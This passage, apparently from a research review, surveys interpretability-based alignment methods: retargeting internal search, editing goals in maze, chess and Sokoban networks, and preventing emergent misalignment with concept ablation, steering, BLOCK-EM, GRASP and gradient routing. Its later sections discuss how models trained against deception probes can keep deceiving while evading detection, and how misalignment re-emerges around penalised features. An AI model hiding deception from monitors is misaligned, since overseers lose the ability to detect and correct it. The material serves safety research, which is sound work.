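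Byrnes calls the plan mediocre. He knows of no strong reason to expect it to work or to be sure it would fail. In 2023 he considered it the least bad plan he had for this kind of AI.

### Goals in words

Seth Herd (2024) groups the proposals of Wentworth and Byrnes with a third, in which developers give a language-model agent its goal in words. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to plan and act. Herd calls these approaches "goals selected from learned knowledge" and contrasts them with building up a goal through rewards.

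Herd compares this to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. If the teacher could only show it examples of people helping each other, the alien might learn the idea of charity instead, with a hint of condescension. A teacher who could read its mind could wait until it thought about kindness and then tell it that this was what the word meant. Herd also expects concepts learned by prediction to be better than any that rewards could produce, because a predictive system can compare its whole prediction with what happened, whereas a reward is a single number.

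Giving an agent goals in words is by far the easiest of the three, since it requires no access to activations. Herd suggests a goal like making sure a particular team can shut the agent down to adjust it. He thinks current models understand such an instruction well enough, though he wouldn't trust them to understand "human flourishing" in every context. But a prompt is only an input, and how strongly it guides the model depends on earlier training.

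The contrast with rewards is not entirely sharp. Herd concedes that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with the help of written principles, selects goals from learned knowledge in one important sense, since the model must already understand the principles. He excludes it because it applies them through reinforcement learning. A commenter suggested that even ordinary fine-tuning on human feedback may select goals from learned knowledge, if it mainly selects among behaviours the model has already learned.

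There is some mathematical support for this. When developers penalise a model for drifting from its original version $\pi_0$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training on a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training reweights answers the original model could already give. Suppose it answers like a sincere adviser 10% of the time and like a flatterer 30% of the time, and both earn the same reward. Both may become more common, but flattery will still be three times as common as sincerity. The model has acquired a goal from what it had already learned, but the developers haven't chosen between sincerity and flattery. Editing the goal directly would let them choose, if they could tell the two apart in the model's activations.

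### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to Wentworth's third step. It used one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

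Across about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged, a simple statistical model used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the cheese seems to attract the agent more when it is visibly near.

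Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels had high values at the location of the cheese. To test them, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

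They then set one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5, at the point in a channel that corresponded to a chosen square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across many squares, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for the direct path of $n$ steps to each square:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct next step. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the end after deviating.

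Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target, so the network still tended to head for that corner, and this tendency worked against the edit.

It is also debatable whether this changes the agent's goal, because an agent that still wants cheese but has a false belief about where the cheese is would behave the same way. In a related test, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. The agent then pursued the cheese less, often as though it could not see any. The edit specifies a location in a maze, and the experiment doesn't show that the same channels could hold any other kind of goal.

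### Looking ahead in chess

Retargeting also requires an internal search, and some of the best evidence that networks can learn something like one comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

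The network has a separate list of activations for each square of the board. The researchers ran it on a slightly altered position and copied one square's activations into its run on the original. Copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the one they had altered and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

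One attention head seemed to carry information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could also identify the later move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues would call the network's behavior search only if it compared different lines of play, which they did not test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs that the network considers several lines and looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The effects varied considerably between types of puzzle.

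Even a network that searches well may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong, even though the signs of look-ahead were still there. Later layers increasingly favoured cautious play, and in 68.3% of these puzzles the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of them.

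The network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's critic assigned high value to the end wall, but its actor ran straight through it. This complicates both Wentworth's plan and Byrnes's, because even if someone gave the search a new goal or edited the values, a later habit could still determine what the system does.

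The chess experiments interfered with the network's plans for winning, and the edits for caution changed how it played to win, but none of the experiments was meant to give it a different goal.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues went further and replaced one plan with another. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in world model or search program and learned only from rewards.

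For each square, linear probes could decode whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which direction. Other probes could decode whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Together, these readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the readings predicted its later actions better.

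To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' own directions to its activations at chosen squares,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations for a square and $w_k$ is the probe's direction for a class such as "never" or "down". They marked the short route "never" at every step, and marked the start of the long route with the direction they wanted. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested the edits on 200 levels of each type, and repeated them with random directions of about the same size.

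| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Same edit, random directions | Box takes the long way | Same edit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between the five sets of directions. Perhaps some of the edits disrupted the short route by accident. The box experiment in the third layer gives the clearest result, because random edits rarely succeeded there. It is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect.

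The edits changed the agent's route, but it still pushed boxes onto targets, and the researchers counted an attempt as a failure if it did not. Nobody found a variable for "boxes on targets" that could hold some other objective, such as keeping the boxes apart. These experiments don't show whether the agent has a general search that accepts only one kind of problem, or whether its search and its goal are so mixed together that no such variable exists.

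### Plans and subgoals in language models

Language models are more likely to have a general goal slot, because people constantly give them new tasks, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Researchers have often treated a probe that predicts a model's later words as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) objects that such a probe could also work on a model that was listing even numbers, which needs no plan. It counts something as planning only if the model represents a future word or concept, and that representation also leads it to write a context in which the word fits. In earlier work on rhyme, for example, researchers changed the rhyming word a model was going to use, and the model changed the preceding words to suit.

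*Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes places where a probe can find information about a plan from places where changing that information alters the output. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mainly probe results, which are the weaker evidence. A language model moved through a grid towards a goal, and probes found a rough map in its activations that included the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next move, so the goal's position might have to be edited before the reasoning begins.

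*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to finding a slot for goals. In models doing multi-step programming tasks, it found attention heads whose output represents the next subgoal separately from the code that will achieve it. The same representation could trigger that step in a different programming language, which requires different text. A small probe could also describe the representation in words. Outside programming, these descriptions revealed the unstated rule in a set of examples and the intentions of a misaligned model.

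This is an advance on the maze network because the subgoals can be many things, not just locations. But a subgoal is part of a larger task, and Wentworth wants to replace the outermost goal. A model asked to build a website may represent "now sort the list" in these heads, while the reason for sorting comes from the prompt or from tendencies that fine-tuning has spread across its weights. Changing "sort" to "reverse" would change that step but probably not the overall project.

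### Is there a search to retarget?

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubted that the AI systems people worry about would work by retargetable search. The idea of a separate search process is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. He also argued that searching takes a lot of computation, so training should favour shortcuts. A system may compare ten plans, or even a million, but he thought that how it came up with them mattered most.

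Suppose training for an old goal has shaped which plans a system comes up with, so that only one in a thousand would help with the new goal. If the system compares ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that any of them is useful, so changing how it makes its final choice would do very little.

Wentworth replied that shortcuts often serve many goals. A* search, a standard path-finding algorithm, always extends the partial route $n$ with the lowest

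$$c(n) + \hat{d}(n)$$

where $c(n)$ is the cost so far and $\hat{d}(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. Shah worried that developers would need to replace the estimate as well as the destination. But one can often produce an estimate automatically by relaxing the problem. If the walls of a maze are ignored, the remaining cost is the straight-line distance, which anyone can calculate for any destination. The shortcut depends on the environment and not on the goal.

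Results from the maze network give each of them some support. A single edit could redirect the network to many places, but it reached a place less reliably the further that place was from the route to its original destination. This would be expected if some of its learned behaviors were useful only for reaching that destination.

People are another test case for retargeting search. Wentworth gives the example of a colleague who has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas, and choose from hundreds of applicants, and who must therefore be able to direct their planning at very different ends. Shah did not think one could easily retarget an adult's search, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought one could, though the result would pursue its target single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal person.

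Shah then asked what sets the goals of a search like this. If some other part of the system chooses a new goal from moment to moment, developers would have to remove that part or align it too. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but he still expected search to play a small role compared with skills tuned to particular tasks.

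### Skills that serve only the old goal

Another commenter, Mark Xu, focused on competition between AI systems. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search, which one could retarget, with many shortcuts for judging who is winning. If someone gave it the goal of having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help, and it would have to learn the new game almost from scratch.

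Xu expects specialised knowledge to multiply a system's speed, so that a general method can't keep up. He gives the example of sorting ten cards. Shuffling them until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, which exploits the structure of the problem, needs about 24 comparisons. An AI retargeted to human values might therefore do its job badly and lose out to AIs that kept their original goals. It would also have trouble building specialised tools for that job because, like its developers, it would struggle to train anything on a goal that nobody can measure.

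One reply was that the most dangerous AIs will be general ones, which must be able to apply their abilities to new tasks, though not necessarily equally well to all of them. If developers could retarget every relevant AI, some inefficiency would be acceptable. Xu answered that even moderate competition would matter, because he expected a gap more like the one between modern deep learning and the methods it replaced.

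This argument is partly about how many developers would cooperate, which no experiment on a network can settle. But the chess results support Xu on the technical point, because Leela's look-ahead and its learned preference for caution came from the same training and are not cleanly separable.

### What partial interpretability can do

Retargeting also requires a lot from interpretability. Shah compared it with debate, a method in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. If a debater could show only that certain activations in its opponent concerned making pathogens, the judge would have useful evidence. That would not be enough to retarget the opponent, because a developer would need to find the whole search and the right concept before editing anything.

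A commenter suggested that if tools could detect a system's goal but not change it, developers could stop a training run when they saw the wrong goal forming, adjust the setup, and try again. This is more practical, but it gives up the proposal's main advantage because training would again have to produce the goal. Each restart would also favour systems whose detected goals looked right.

### A concept too vague to aim at

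A later critique of retargeting imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. Someone who wants to help him can't just look up the answer, because "soul" doesn't match what he cares about. The helper has to work out what does, perhaps an animal's capacity to suffer.

An AI's concept of human flourishing could be as imprecise as the altruist's concept of a soul. A system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, which might be enough to predict how people use a phrase but not to choose between two radically different futures. Retargeting does not improve the concept. At first the AI might do what people wanted. But as it learned more, it could face a much larger version of de Blanc's problem of the third square, because it could refine the concept in several ways and the original edit would not determine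 which.

The critique suggests making the target part of the reward throughout training, so that the system has a reason to learn the concept in more detail. Wentworth also wanted to retarget during training, but for a different reason, which was to stop a bad goal from taking hold. But developers would need a good specification of the target to compute the reward. If they had only a rough proxy, the system would learn the proxy in more detail instead.

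Byrnes largely accepts the objection. He describes the concept of human flourishing as a not very coherent bundle of associations, and expects these associations to start conflicting as the AI learns new things. The AI would then somehow settle on what it cared about, and his plan gives people no control over the result.

Herd is somewhat more hopeful, because a system that understands language has learned how the meanings of words depend on context. But he too expects that no concept will be perfect, so he prefers a more modest goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me". People could then correct the AI when the concept failed, as long as it still understood what checking meant.

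Sincere helpfulness is harder to find in the activations than human flourishing. Developers can show the AI a video of people flourishing, but to find the activations for "I am being sincerely helpful", they would have to record them while the AI was being sincerely helpful. Byrnes points out that its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending. With a language-model agent, developers can write the goal as an instruction, but they then rely on training to make the agent sincere.

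## Editing concepts during training to change what is learned

Retargeting edits a system's goal after the system has learned a range of concepts. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing a network's activations or weight updates while it trains. The examples and the task stay the same, but the network has to learn without relying on some unwanted concept, or has to store what it learns in a part that developers can later delete. With CoinRun, for instance, developers could have blocked the agent's representation of the end wall during training, hoping it would learn to use the coin, though it might instead have just learned to keep moving right.

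### A narrow lesson that spreads

Most tests of these methods use emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were harmful, as were 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

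Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a misleading coincidence in the data. A model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on the persona $p$, or kind of author, that it imitates:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Every training example seems to come from someone who hides flaws in code on purpose, so training makes that persona more likely on all prompts, including those that aren't about code. Flawed code and a malicious author always appear together in the training data, so the data alone don't separate them.

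### Removing a direction while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning to deal with this. They look for directions in the activations with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Researchers pick out the directions that represent an unwanted concept and delete them at every training step. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the new activations are

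$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. Later layers receive nothing along $v$, so the network can't reduce its training loss by using that direction there. After training, the researchers stop deleting the direction and test the model without the deletion. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

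How deleting a direction affects the task depends on the direction's role in it. When *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned a medical model, blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

Nadaf found a much larger drawback. To find the directions to delete, Nadaf had an ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion parameters read the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf then deleted these directions while fine-tuning the model on openly bad advice. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting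 the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. The drop is partly an artifact of measurement, since both scores came from the same alignment ratings. It may also be unavoidable when the task is to be a reckless adviser. Nadaf's experiment therefore can't show whether the model lost a malicious disposition or just the ability to play a bad character.

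It does show that timing matters. When Nadaf deleted the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment went away.

### Adding a trait so that the weights need not learn it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compute a "persona vector" for a trait, such as flattery, from a description of it in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this vector as the difference between the means of two groups of activations, taken at the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. Subtracting the vector from a finished model's activations can suppress the trait. In preventative steering, developers instead add the vector during fine-tuning, $h' = h + c\,v$, and remove it afterwards.

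A toy model shows why adding an unwanted trait can help. Suppose the training data call for a trait at strength 1, and the network can produce it through two features with strengths $a$ and $b$, both 0 at the start. If developers supply an amount $c$, the loss is

$$L = (1 - c - a - b)^2$$

Without steering, training raises $a + b$ to 1. With $c = 1$, the loss is already zero, so training does not change the weights, and the trait disappears when the developers remove the vector. With $c = 0.6$, training still raises $a + b$ to 0.4. With $c = -1$, which steers the model away from the trait, training raises $a + b$ to 2, so the finished model has twice as much of the trait as it would without steering.

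Drake and Eberstadt saw something like this last case. When they steered a model away from a misaligned persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They repeated this result with three random seeds, and steering along random directions did not raise the rate. They conclude that removing the persona works when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is open. But Nadaf deleted the persona during training on openly bad advice and it didn't backfire, so the method of removal probably matters too. Deletion prevents the network from compensating along the persona direction, while steering does not.

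Preventative steering often removes only part of a trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination. Without steering, the models' trait scores rose to 89–100%. The table shows the results at the strongest steering they tried. Its last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training on the hallucination data.

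| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed how often the models refused harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. The steering may mostly have restored refusals that training on the hallucination data had probably weakened. For Llama, 61% of harmful requests succeeded after training on these data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the largest model, one measure of harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% while another rose from 42% to 59%.

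Scores on a test of general knowledge moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering changed, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed all of this. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a direction labelled "hallucination" can contain much besides hallucination, a known weakness of finding directions by subtracting one average from another.

Developers can also supply the trait through a training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt report that this "inoculation" reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code from 4.75% to 0.0%. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), only prompts with an appropriate meaning work, and the model may learn to show the trait when something in the context triggers it. The paper tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would work in reinforcement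 learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that both inoculation and preventative steering make it harder for a model to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

### Blocking only what training adds

Deleting a concept also deletes whatever useful work it did before fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the concept in place and penalise the model only for strengthening it. They compared a normal Llama model with a misaligned copy to find features that had changed, then tested which of them controlled the behaviour. Pushing a feature one way had to make the normal model misaligned, and pushing it the other way had to make the misaligned copy better. They kept 20 features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, $z_k$ is its strength in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its strength in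 a frozen copy of the original. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

with the difference reversed for features that fall with misalignment. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, a fairly strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. The model became about 4% worse at the task, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. In their comparison, this was a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation. The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice and still worked for the other subjects, so they captured something more general than finance.

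These results are for one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. It also came back when they froze the later layers, which suggests that the cause was not those layers learning to work around the penalty. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's while generating each answer. So misalignment still depended on that layer, apparently through other features. They searched the layer again and found more features that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept the rate lower.

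The toy model gives the same result. If developers hold $a$ at 0, the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is $-2(1 - b)$, so training keeps raising $b$ until it reaches 1 and the trait is as strong as it would be without the intervention. Preventative steering with $c = 1$ removes the slope for both features, even if nobody has found one of them. In practice, developers don't know the right value of $c$, and the vector they add may not match everything the data teach.

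Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to avoid having to name the unwanted concept at all. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. After an ordinary first run, they take the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix, $uv^\top$, and discard everything else from that run. In the second run, they remove this component from every weight gradient $G$:

$$G' = G - \langle G, uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

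The model keeps what it already represented along this component, but to a first approximation, training can't add to it. GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model while keeping 98% of the task performance. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. In a model fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, GRASP more than halved the political drift on other subjects.

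GRASP assumes that the unwanted lesson is consistent across examples and surprising to the model, while the task is spread over many different skills. If $s$ is the average strength of the unwanted lesson, $m$ the strength of the task and $r$ the number of skills, then, ignoring sampling error, the match between the component it finds and the true one is at least $1 - 2m/(s\sqrt{r})$. With $m/s = 0.1$ and $r = 25$, this lower bound is 0.96. But if the most consistent lesson in the data is one the developers want, such as asking before deleting a file, GRASP could remove that instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component first, which brings back the problem of interpreting it.

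Nadaf also removed persona directions from the weight gradients but saw almost no effect (26.6% misaligned answers compared with 26.7%). Those directions came from the model's activations and barely overlapped with the weight changes that carried the misalignment. GRASP succeeded with directions taken from the weight changes themselves. A direction that works well for detecting a concept in activations can therefore be useless for controlling how training encodes that concept in the weights.

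### Deciding where a network stores a concept

Gradient routing avoids the search by fixing a concept's location in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose a mask $m$ for each piece of training data. If $a$ is a layer's output, the next layer receives

$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where "stop" passes the value forward but blocks the gradient on its way back. The sum always equals $a$, so the model's prediction doesn't change. With $m = 1$ for one activation and 0 for the rest, the example can teach the network only through that activation.

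In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and routed the word "California" to a single activation in the middle layers. The words most closely tied to that activation also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. Raising the activation made the model write about California. They call the gathering of related material "absorption". Their explanation is that once a region has learned something useful from the routed data, it also helps to predict similar data, so the network has less reason to learn the same thing elsewhere.

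Most later work uses this technique to remove dangerous knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, let articles labelled as biology update only a reserved part of it, and then set that part to zero. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. When a common method was used to remove the knowledge after training, restoring it took only 13 million tokens. Routing the updates slowed general learning by about 6%. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar technique to existing models by moving hazardous knowledge into removable components.

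This is good evidence that developers can decide where in a network a broad topic is learned. Because of absorption, they don't need to label every example. But absorption also makes the boundary of the concept hard to control. Routing "California" also routed Oregon, which the developers hadn't specified.

### Goodfire's programme

Goodfire, which trained a model on probe readings in *Features as Rewards*, wants to combine such methods into what it calls intentional design. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company proposes to examine what a model would learn from each example and then choose which parts to keep.

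Its illustration is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at maths and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to the activations at each token $t$, and scores every sparse autoencoder feature by

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

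where $a_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ its direction. The scores show pirate features and maths features, along with others such as encouraging language. A person could then ask for the maths without the pirate. Eventually, a language model with a written constitution might make this choice for every example.

The scores describe a gradient, but the hard part is acting on them. Goodfire acknowledges that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because the model learns the same thing another way. It claims to have algorithms that work and have not yet been circumvented during training, but the essay doesn't describe them or give results. Its main example is the hallucination experiment, which used probes to compute a reward, not to select parts of a gradient, so it does little to support the central claim. Goodfire also acknowledges that current techniques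 can shape only relatively simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's components may drift as it trains.

Critics object that choosing among components is safe only if developers have found all of them and interpreted them correctly. Otherwise, they argue, training will put the unwanted lesson into components that nobody has interpreted, and developers may also lose the readings they need to check the result. Misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM, which is direct evidence of the first of these problems.

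Goodfire's answer is to avoid working against what the model would learn from the data. Preventative steering shows how this might work, because supplying a trait during training removes the pressure to learn it by any route. The objection is therefore weaker against some methods than others. However, Goodfire's answer doesn't help with wrong labels, and the side effects that Tang and colleagues found came from a vector that developers would have thought they understood.

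### Choosing between two destinations

Nearly all of these experiments remove something from a model. Removing a malicious persona changes how the model generalises from narrow training, but it doesn't determine what the model will pursue instead. Cloud and colleagues came closest to choosing a goal, in a small grid world with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted to train an agent to go to the diamond, but in most episodes the training process had no information about which square the agent had reached. The agent's input included which squares were under observation.

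Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward of −1 for reaching an observed ghost and +1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid observed ghosts and visit nearby unobserved ones. As with the vault and the looped camera, the reward could not penalise what the supervisors could not see.

Cloud and colleagues then gave the agent two small networks, or "experts", one for the diamond and one for the ghost. An observed episode updated only the expert for the square where it ended, while unobserved episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert, and the agent headed for diamonds even when neither square was under observation. At an observation rate of 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did at 30%.

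Here, developers did select what an agent pursued, without a reward that could distinguish good behaviour from bad in every case. But they had named both destinations in advance and could recognise each at least some of the time. The agent also had to behave sensibly with half of its experts switched off, and Cloud and colleagues warn that agents will not always do so. An assistant that helps people and one that flatters them use much the same knowledge and language, so switching off a "flattery" expert might also remove skills that the assistant needs to help.

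## What optimisation does to the concept and to the reading of it

Many of the methods described so far use a reading of a network's internals in training, as a reward, a penalty or a direction to delete. The main objection is that such a reading is itself a proxy. If a model is trained to lower a deception probe's score, it may stop deceiving, or it may keep deceiving with activations that the probe scores as honest, and both changes improve the score equally.

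Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on the tools they use to find out. He called breaking this rule "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would lose the ability to see the model's thinking where they need it most. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, where models kept an unwanted behaviour after a probe stopped detecting it.

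### The value of an unused detector

Even if training on a probe improves a model, developers can no longer use that probe as an independent check. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and a probe that was not used in training catches 90% of these with no false alarms. If developers discard every model it flags, about 1.1% of the remaining models are deceptive. Now suppose they train on the probe instead, which removes the deception from half of the deceptive models and hides it in the other half. Every model then passes the probe, but 5% are deceptive, which is worse than the 1.1% left when the probe is used only as a test. Training would have to remove the deception from about 89% of the deceptive models to do as well.

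This comparison assumes that developers would discard an expensive model. Discarding models also selects for those that pass, though one decision per finished model applies far less pressure than thousands of training updates.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), an essay by an interpretability researcher, replies that all training puts pressure on some proxy. Developers accept this pressure on behaviour and mostly avoid it on the chain of thought, and the researcher sees no reason in principle to forbid it on activations. Training with internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. The researcher doubts there is much to lose yet, because no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as a final test.

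That is a fair description of current tools, but if a probe is too unreliable to test a model, training on it is doubtful too. A commenter gave a better reason for treating internals differently. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if they train on the chain of thought, they can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have no deeper level left to check. The researcher replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that a nonlinear probe, or a probe for another concept, might still work after a linear one had failed.

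They also disagreed about what companies would do. The researcher expected that no leading developer would use internals in training without a large benefit, because the engineering would be too troublesome. Another commenter thought the changes would take a few days. The first commenter worried that companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it damaged their detectors, when companies should have to show that it doesn't before adopting it.

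### Gradients, rewards and refitting

The essay argues that the risk depends on how developers use a probe's score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the mathematics. Let $g$ be the probe's score for a text $\tau$ that the model writes, $\rho(g)$ the resulting penalty, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes that text. With one reading per text, the gradient of the average penalty is

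$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(g)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(g)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(g)\,\nabla_\theta\, g\big]$$

Following the first term makes heavily penalised texts less likely, while following the second lowers a given text's score by changing the model's activations for that text. If developers pass gradients through the probe, training follows both terms and can reduce the penalty without changing the output text.

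If they use the score only as a reward, the second term drops out. The activations may still shift as the weights change, but training doesn't directly optimise that shift. With a frozen copy, as in *Features as Rewards*, the score of a given text can't change.

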